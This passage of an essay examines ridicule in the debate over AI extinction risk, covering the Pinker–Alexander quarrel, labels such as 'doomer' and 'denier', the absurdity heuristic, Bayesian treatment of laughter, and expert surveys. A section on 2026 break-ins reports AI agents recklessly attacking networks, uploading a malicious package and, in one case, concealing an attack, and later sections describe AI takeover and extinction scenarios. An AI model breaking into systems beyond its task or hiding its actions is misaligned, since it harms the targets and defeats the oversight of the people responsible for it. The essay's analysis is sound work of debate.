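LeCun has not changed his mind. Smith (2025), in *The rise of Yann LeCun*, reported in November 2025 that he was planning to leave Meta for a startup of his own, and by May 2026 he had left. That month, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive", and said that some high-school students were depressed because they took them seriously. (In Angelo (2026), *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*, the same phrase describes executives who exaggerate job losses.) If he is right about the students, people should be careful how they talk about extinction, but the students' depression doesn't make extinction any less likely.

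### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

The longest recent quarrel about mockery began on September 20, 2026, and involved Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander. Pinker is a cognitive scientist who was sceptical of AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast with one ending in which AI exterminates humanity.

Pinker and Alexander had disagreed before, in a 2022 email discussion of the language model GPT-3 that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. Pinker was more impressed by the model's blunders, and Alexander by its abilities. A year later Pinker was already mixing jokes with reasons. In remarks reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he said that the discussions ignored every source of knowledge outside "the theater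 of the imagination", that parts of the movement had "jumped the shark", and that their reasoning piled one dubious assumption on another. The last point is a real objection, because a chain of doubtful steps is less likely to hold than any one of them.

Alexander complained on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position in a public debate. In a second post, he accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people worried about AI were afraid only because they were male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" made them untrustworthy, and that they should be laughed out of the room. Those charges, if anyone made them, have no bearing on what AI will do.

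In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate, saying that such events reward zingers and are no way to find the truth. He apologized for any offense and denied ever calling Alexander paranoid. But he stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, and said that attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person.

The distinction is sound, but it protects Pinker less than he suggests. As Marraud points out, calling an assertion ridiculous also implies that the speaker should have known better, and "paranoid" can only describe people. Pinker's denial addresses only what he himself called Alexander, but Alexander had also complained about what Pinker repeated from others.

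Pinker's first example of a preposterous scenario was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns human bodies into raw material for paperclips. The example is deliberately silly, and laughing at it does not rebut the principle it illustrates, which is that a very intelligent system can still pursue a pointless goal. Russell makes the same point with a self-driving car, which does not start refusing certain addresses as it becomes a better driver.

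Pinker did offer arguments, and *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the first of four. Pinker wrote that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

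Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of the human level. He pointed out that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, as one would expect if there were a general ability. He also noted that Pinker had doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple arithmetic, and they did. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

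Alexander has a much stronger case than Pinker on whether AI will keep improving. Pinker's point about experiments still holds, because even a brilliant machine would have to test a new weapon or wait for results. A machine cleverer than people also would not necessarily kill them, and the later dispute turned to that question. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody that awards points to each man, Robbins (2026) reports that Pinker was reassured by AI's dependence on humans for chips and electricity, while Alexander expected people to hand over control.

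Both men also wrote things meant to hurt. Alexander said that he would have liked to challenge Pinker to a duel, but California law forbids it. He wrote that it would satisfy him to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage, ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence and watch him squirm. In November, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) used that phrase as its first heading and put the extinction scene from *AI 2027* beneath it.

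| Passage | What remains without the joke | Replaces or accompanies an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander imagines asking "Really? Really?" | Nothing | Replaces one, though he answers Pinker's points elsewhere in the letter |
| Alexander says that GPT-4 could add 2+1 "just fine" | Pinker's doubt about larger models was mistaken | Accompanies |
| Pinker puts "Really? Really?" above the extinction scene | Nothing in the heading or the quotation | Replaces |
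| Pinker says that Alexander's odds of extinction exceed Marco Rubio's of winning the 2028 Republican nomination | The odds are high | Replaces |
| Pinker calls Alexander's odds "moods with decimal points", as Robbins reports | The numbers express a feeling and have no calculation behind them | Accompanies |

The last of these is Pinker's best joke. Alexander puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, and it is fair to ask how he reached that estimate. But the same objection applies to anyone who is sure the chance is tiny.

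Another of Pinker's jokes is misleading. He notes that 2027 was the forecasters' most likely year and that it is "about six weeks from now", as if they had expected the world to end by then. But the killing in the scene he quotes happens in mid-2030.

### Doomer, decel and AI safety cult

A doomer is someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe, and the label is usually pejorative. Before the AI debate, in the 2000s, people used the word for those who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society. It is now common in headlines, such as *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026).

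The label "doomer" makes a factual claim about what someone believes, but there is no agreement on how high a person's estimate of the risk must be for it to apply. Alexander, whose estimate is up to one in three, half accepts the label in the title of his post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, accepts it fully. At a Yale meeting in June 2023, according to Taylor, 42% of 119 chief executives said that AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years, yet few people would call them doomers. Even when the label fits, it gives no reason to think that the belief is false.

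"Decel" is short for "decelerationist". It spread on Twitter in 2022 and 2023 among supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and its resemblance to "incel" makes it more insulting. Opponents of regulation still use it for people who want to slow AI down. Its literal meaning accurately describes some of them, including the technologists and researchers who signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause. They would presumably accept the description, though perhaps not the word.

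The label becomes unfair when critics apply it to anyone who mentions a danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars. Russell replied by asking whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity".

The phrase "AI safety cult" refers to the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky and his forum LessWrong, and sometimes to the whole field. The investor Marc Andreessen brought the charge to a wide audience in a 2023 essay. Yudkowsky had warned his own readers about the danger of becoming a cult in a 2007 post called *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*. More recently, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) makes the same charge, with section titles such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky’s Apostles".

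This label comes with the most serious factual claims of the three. Duncan alleges abusive experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy, and says that this history matters because former members now ask the public to trust them on AI. If the allegations are true, they are a reason not to take those people's word, but they don't affect an argument that outsiders can check for themselves. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) uses religious mockery to argue that the AI companies' fixation on "a coming machine god" is making ordinary security failures worse. Without the mockery, this is a claim about priorities that someone could test.

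In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Roman Yampolskiy (2021) compiled a long list of insults used in the argument over AI risk, including "crypto-religious", "luddite", "comical", "technophobic", "AI weenies" and "nerd Apocalypse". Only a few hint at a reason, but the list omits the surrounding text, which may have included arguments. Yampolskiy attributes many of the rudest to a web developer's critique that he also used as a source for his catalogue of sceptical arguments, so the critique evidently contained arguments as well as insults.

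### Ostriches and deniers

Yampolskiy has his own label for the other side, "AI risk denier", which he says he first used in a 2015 paper. He compares such people to climate change deniers. He reserves "pure denialism" for rejecting the risks of existing systems, and calls doubts about superintelligence scepticism because the evidence for its risks is weaker. He also describes sceptics as "very smart, ethical human beings".

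Without the insult, Yampolskiy's claim is that people who deny AI risk contradict a scientific consensus. He means the consensus of the AI safety community, which many people join because they are already worried, so their agreement proves little. Surveys of AI researchers in general are better evidence. Climate scientists also have long records of measurements, while Yampolskiy concedes that nobody can yet test a superintelligent system.

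In September 2026 Futrelle put "AI Risk Deniers" in a headline and called the season a "cockroach summer", on the theory that one visible cockroach means an infestation. Futrelle supports the joke with an argument, listing break-ins by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and inferring that others have gone unreported. The break-ins are strong evidence against the claim that current AI is harmless. They are weaker evidence that extinction is coming, though Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thought that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The label "deniers" also fits some well-known sceptics badly. The subtitle of Pinker's first letter to Alexander says that the dangers of AI are real.

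Calling sceptics ostriches, or saying they have their heads in the sand, accuses them of refusing to look at the evidence. Yampolskiy names one category of objection "Heads in the Sand" and files it under bias. The charge is true of some people, such as Krueger's colleagues, who dismissed the danger without knowing the arguments. But a sceptic can also look at the evidence and judge it insufficient. The charge is false of Pinker, whose November reply takes most of an hour to read, and of Jerry Kaplan, who went through the rogue-agent incidents with Lehmann and explained what he thought they did and did not show.

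Some of the counter-mockery comes from careful writers. Russell describes much of the opposition as "denial" and lists a few arguments that he says "hardly merit refutation". One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. He could have refuted it in a sentence, since calculators can do only arithmetic. He answers most of the other objections at length, but he also suspects that AI researchers who call superhuman AI impossible are being tribal, and he ends by asking everyone to stop the "tribal name-calling".

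In 2023 a neuroscientist writing in The Intrinsic Perspective called the pace of AI progress "an embarrassment for Pinker" and other cognitive scientists. The underlying premise is that their expertise had been of little help in understanding AI. If so, Pinker's credentials count for less, but this doesn't rebut his arguments.

Both sides also make accusations about money. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes accounts on X that call the warnings a "psyop", a paid campaign to mislead the public, perhaps on behalf of the big AI companies. Johnston replies that industry insiders and political groups are promoting this accusation for their own reasons, but acknowledges that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings. The Hugging Face attack happened regardless of who paid for what.

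## When sounding absurd counts as evidence against a claim

Most bizarre claims are false, and nobody has time to examine them all. Someone who gets an email about a perpetual motion machine can delete it without studying the diagrams and almost never regret it. People who dismiss AI existential risk because it sounds absurd rely on the same instinct, which may or may not work well on claims of this kind.

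### Reid's laughter and Lewis's incredulous stare

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave ridicule a narrower role than Shaftesbury had. In *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), Reid held that all reasoning rests on first principles that nobody can prove, such as the principle that the things we see and touch really exist. Someone who denies one of these is hard to argue with, because there is no more certain premise to argue from. Reid thought that nature had given people a sense of the ridiculous for such cases, and that laughter is the proper response.

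This gives little support to people who laugh at AI risk. "Machines will never overpower humanity" is a prediction about a new technology, which people can debate using evidence. Appealing to the principle that the future will resemble the past doesn't help the mockers, because a version strict enough to rule out dangerous AI would also have ruled out nuclear weapons.

The American philosopher David Lewis held that every possible world exists and is as real as ours, including worlds with talking donkeys. He complained that people met this with an "incredulous stare" more often than with an argument. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis conceded that the conflict with common sense counted seriously against his theory, but he kept the theory because he thought it solved enough philosophical problems to outweigh that objection. Many philosophers disagree with his conclusion, but his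 approach is sensible. He counted absurdity against a theory and accepted that good enough reasons could outweigh it.

### The absurdity heuristic and where it fails

The absurdity heuristic is the mental shortcut of judging a claim improbable because it is very unlike what one is used to. Absurdity bias is the error that results when someone uses the shortcut where it is unreliable. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, describes three circumstances in which this happens:

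1. Someone knows the underlying laws and can calculate. A rising object looks absurd because most objects fall, but anyone who can work out the forces on a helium balloon should trust the calculation.
2. Someone has other abstract evidence that ought to override the first impression. Yudkowsky's example is research suggesting that extra spending on medicine has no net effect, which people reject because everyone knows that medicine cures. (The research is itself contested.)
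3. The subject changes too much for past experience to be a guide. Yudkowsky thinks that this is true of most forecasts fifty years ahead.

In 1913 the inventor Lee de Forest faced a fraud charge over his "absurd and deliberately misleading" statements that people would soon be able to send a human voice across the Atlantic. Engineers did this by radio in 1915.

AI existential risk falls under the third circumstance. Conitzer (2026) observes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI systems that design better AI systems were an abstract, futuristic idea until recently, and that companies are now starting to pursue them. But the first circumstance does not apply. Conitzer argues that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes, so we have no calculation, like the one for the balloon, to replace the first impression. Someone who stops trusting the absurdity heuristic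 here should be less sure that the danger is unreal, but that alone is not a reason to think it likely.

Yudkowsky also makes a stronger claim, that over the last few centuries people who cried "Absurd!" about the future would have done better to say "I don't know". A commenter on the post objected that this considers only the absurd-sounding things that happened and leaves out those that didn't. The objection is a good one, because the claim depends on what share of absurd-sounding predictions came true, and Yudkowsky doesn't give that figure. Suppose that one forecaster gives every such prediction a 1% chance and another gives each one 50%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way of grading forecasts, the first does worse only if more than about 15% of the predictions come true. If the first forecaster takes "absurd" to mean one in a million, the threshold falls to about 5%.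 The arithmetic does support a milder warning, that when "absurd" means a very low probability, a few wrong dismissals can outweigh many correct ones.

### Alexander's answer

Scott Alexander made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. A reader asked whether "that's absurd" was a good enough argument from someone who believes in AI risk, which many people also find absurd. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander replies that every argument eventually relies on judging something absurd. If he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would still be assuming that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. If he checked that, he would still be assuming that they have no secret construction technology.

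Alexander's solution is for writers to stop at the first point their audience accepts. Mocking Neom was fine because his readers already agreed about it, but mockery is not fine when a writer claims to settle a disputed question. Alexander recalls looking for rebuttals to a book on extrasensory perception when he was young and finding only jeers, which crowded out the arguments he wanted. By this standard, calling AI extinction absurd is acceptable among people who all reject the idea, but it is a poor contribution to a debate with people who don't.

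Someone thinking alone has no audience to consult. Alexander accepts Yudkowsky's three circumstances but says that they help only when someone else supplies the contrary facts "on a silver platter". They do not tell a person when to go and look for facts. He offers what he calls parts of a mediocre answer:

- Make predictions and keep score. If things you give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are dismissing claims too soon.
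- Reconsider when someone you trust asks you to and shows you evidence.
- Now and then, check something thoroughly even though you are sure of it.
- Ask why the claim came to your attention at all. A random guess at a number between one and a million needs no rebuttal, but a government's $500 billion plan does, or at least an explanation of why a government would back a bad idea.

The last suggestion is the most useful for AI, but Alexander admits that it is also the most dangerous, because it invites people to explain away a belief by its holder's motives. Claims about extinction get public attention partly because people who build AI make them, and a common explanation is that the companies are advertising how powerful their products are. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that researchers with no company ties are just as worried, and that Dario Amodei was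 already debating the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. That is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, which removes one reason for ignoring the claim, but the claim still has to be examined because he could be wrong.

### How much a laugh is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a laugh should change anyone's mind. In its odds form, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

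The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a strange claim has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. If people laugh at such claims with probability 0.9 when they are false and 0.6 when they are true, the likelihood ratio of a laugh is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or 2/3. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 2 to 27, a probability of about 7%. If the people laughing have instead examined the claim carefully, and laugh with probability 0.9 if it is false but only 0.1 if it is true, the ratio is 1/9. The odds then fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1%.

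| Audience | Laughs if false | Laughs if true | Chance after a laugh | Chance if nobody laughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0.9 | 0.6 | About 7% | About 31% |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.1 | About 1% | 50% |

A casual audience laughs at nearly everything strange, so its laughter is only weak evidence against a claim. If that audience didn't laugh, that would be stronger evidence in the claim's favor.

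Ten casual laughs are more evidence than one only to the extent that people judged the claim separately. If all ten did, their laughs would multiply the odds by 2/3 ten times and leave a probability of about 0.2%. But if all ten are laughing because the claim reminds them of the same film, the other nine laughs add no evidence to the first, and the probability stays at about 7%. Alexander worried about something similar in the Neom case, where readers who already thought the plan silly might treat his mockery as further confirmation. Shared worry is also weaker evidence when the worried people have all read the same few books.

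Someone who starts at 10% because the claim sounds ridiculous, then lowers that estimate because an audience laughs, also risks counting the same impression twice, since the audience is laughing at how ridiculous the claim sounds.

None of this supports people who take mockery as a sign that they are right. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's reply to people who compare themselves with Columbus and the Wright brothers: "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." Mockery would make a claim more likely to be true only if true claims were mocked more than false ones, and they are surely mocked less.

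### What AI researchers think

If the reactions of people who have examined a claim carefully count for more, AI researchers are the obvious people to ask. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 of them in 2024. Alexander reports that more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and that 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

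Pinker's joke about moods with decimal points condenses his objection in *Enlightenment Now* that nobody can rerun history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so a probability for an event like this only shows how confident the speaker feels. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic by counting past cases, by deducing the answer from a theory, or by offering a personal judgment. Only personal judgment is available for human extinction from AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is too weak a basis for burdensome policies, such as restricting open AI models.

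The survey's organizers concede much of this. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace writes that experts' answers often change inconsistently with the wording and that the results are not reliable forecasts. It is also unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind. In a separate study, people who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower. Grace doubts this would happen often, and points out that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%.

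Critics have also suggested that worried researchers are keener to take part. Grace has good evidence against this. The invitation to the near-identical 2023 survey, which reached 2,778 people, did not mention risk. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. But if people who have hardly considered the question give the same number as people who have, the number may not reflect much thought. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he did not think most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis".

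Other surveys have had different results. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that they are not, based on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers. According to Grace, only 4% of those invited to that survey replied, compared with 15% for hers. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

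Pinker is right that the survey's 10% figure doesn't measure the risk. But it does show that many people who know the technology don't find the idea that AI could destroy humanity laughable. Anyone who relied on the assumption that all the experts were laughing should give it up. Grace claims little more than this for the survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closer to careful examination, because its panel members forecast regularly and write down their reasons. The survey ran in May and June 2026 and asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years, which is far short of extinction.

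| If AI progress by 2030 is | Median expert: by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates are still personal judgments. They are high enough that "absurd" does not fairly summarize expert opinion on the risk this century, but they do not support treating catastrophe as nearly certain.

### Film plots and the 2026 break-ins

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, recounts the 2026 break-ins by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. These incidents bear on the habit of dismissing whatever sounds like a film. Anthropic examined four of its own that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package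 to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. OpenAI's agents did try to conceal their attack on Hugging Face.

A few years earlier, a prediction that AI agents would secretly organize an attack on a company would have sounded like a film plot, and anyone who rejected predictions for sounding like films would have wrongly rejected it. The filter would have given false reassurance on the subject people most often use it for. The selection objection applies here too, because films have also featured time machines and armies of humanoid killers, which have not appeared. To test the filter properly, someone would have to collect film-like predictions about AI in advance and count how many came true. Until then, the break-ins are a good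 reason not to use the filter alone, especially on broad claims about what AI systems can do.

These break-ins are weaker evidence about extinction. They would probably happen in a world heading for an AI catastrophe, but also in one where AI systems are capable, careless and still controllable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that their probability is 0.9 in the first world and 0.5 in the second. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, which would raise a 10% estimate to about 17%. That is a real increase, but most of the argument still has to be made, because an AI that can get into a company's network would also have to keep control of enough machines to survive a response, and then be able and inclined to kill or permanently overpower everyone.

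### Gary Marcus's reasons

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks that story fails in its last part. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. Other researchers backed the warning. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, called such scenarios "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies".

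Marcus gives reasons, unlike many people who use the word. He also defends Coxon against false stories about his career and politics, and agrees that superintelligent machines will presumably exist one day. But he argues that even if they wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that would kill every human, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He thinks the best attempt is Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but finds its account of the extinction itself weak. He adds that the people giving these warnings know nothing about how wars work, and that the warnings have brought the AI companies billions in investment.

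Marcus's best point is his demand for a route to extinction. Writers have described such routes, including the one Wennerberg quotes from *AI 2027*, in which an AI silently infects almost everyone with engineered diseases, triggers them with a chemical spray, and hunts down the survivors with drones. Marcus could fairly answer that describing these events does not show that each one is feasible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), published a month after his essay, is more methodical and more cautious. It models the gap between what AI can do and what human safeguards can control, and shows that the gap widens whenever AI capability grows faster than control does. It warns that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate.

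People worried about AI often reply that a beginner cannot say how a chess grandmaster will win, only that the grandmaster will. This is a reasonable answer to someone who demands every move in advance, but it assumes that the stronger player can win the game. Killing everyone, including people on remote islands and in submarines, might be beyond even a very intelligent adversary. Marcus's argument is strong against claims of literal extinction, but much weaker against claims of a permanent loss of control, which also counts as an existential catastrophe and would not require killing everyone.

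His point about war applies only to scenarios that involve a war. If people gradually hand over their economies and armies to AI systems, military history may not help much in predicting the result. The complaint about investment, even if true, is about the effects of the warnings and has no bearing on their accuracy.

Marcus's claim is strongest when limited to his deadline. In his full title, he denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030, and the median expert on the forecasting panel put the chance of even a much smaller catastrophe by then at no more than 1%. He is probably right, but this claim is far more modest than the word "absurd" suggests.

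### Answering sceptics without mockery

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) take several arguments, including the complaint about investment, from newspapers, interviews and blogs and rebuild them as numbered premises. Their method is the opposite of an appeal to ridicule, because they fill in what the critics left unstated and then ask which premises are true. They state the arguments at least as well as most of the arguments' defenders do, even though Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

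According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms by attracting investment, giving technology executives too much influence and turning politicians towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that such talk caused the investment boom, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply. They also note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which suggests he was not distracted from present harms. They grant that some trade-offs between the two kinds of risk are real.

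Another argument is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as recklessness and poor regulation, so society should work on those and need not devote much effort to takeover scenarios. The weakness of this argument is that "failing" is unclear. Familiar faults don't account for every danger, since discoveries that are harmless separately could be dangerous in combination. But if every decision that contributes to a disaster counts as a failing, the argument becomes trivial, and people may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which decisions to avoid.

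Pinker joked that anyone can imagine a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof Doomsday Computer, and that the way to deal with it is simple: "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues treat the joke as the short form of a serious argument, where a mocker on the other side could just call it naive. In this checkpoints argument, humanity will have several chances to stop before a machine can threaten it. People would have to build the machine, automate the economy that supplies it, give it access to weapons and fail to switch it off. Until the economy runs without human labor, a sensible machine would have reason to keep people alive, because it would depend on them as people depend on the plants that produce their oxygen.

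They reply that the later checkpoints offer little protection, because a superintelligence could manipulate people, make money on financial markets and find its own resources. This reply relies heavily on defining superintelligence as an intellect far better than humans at nearly everything. Pinker denies that such an all-purpose intellect is likely, so the reply will not persuade him, but that denial is the premise he has to defend.
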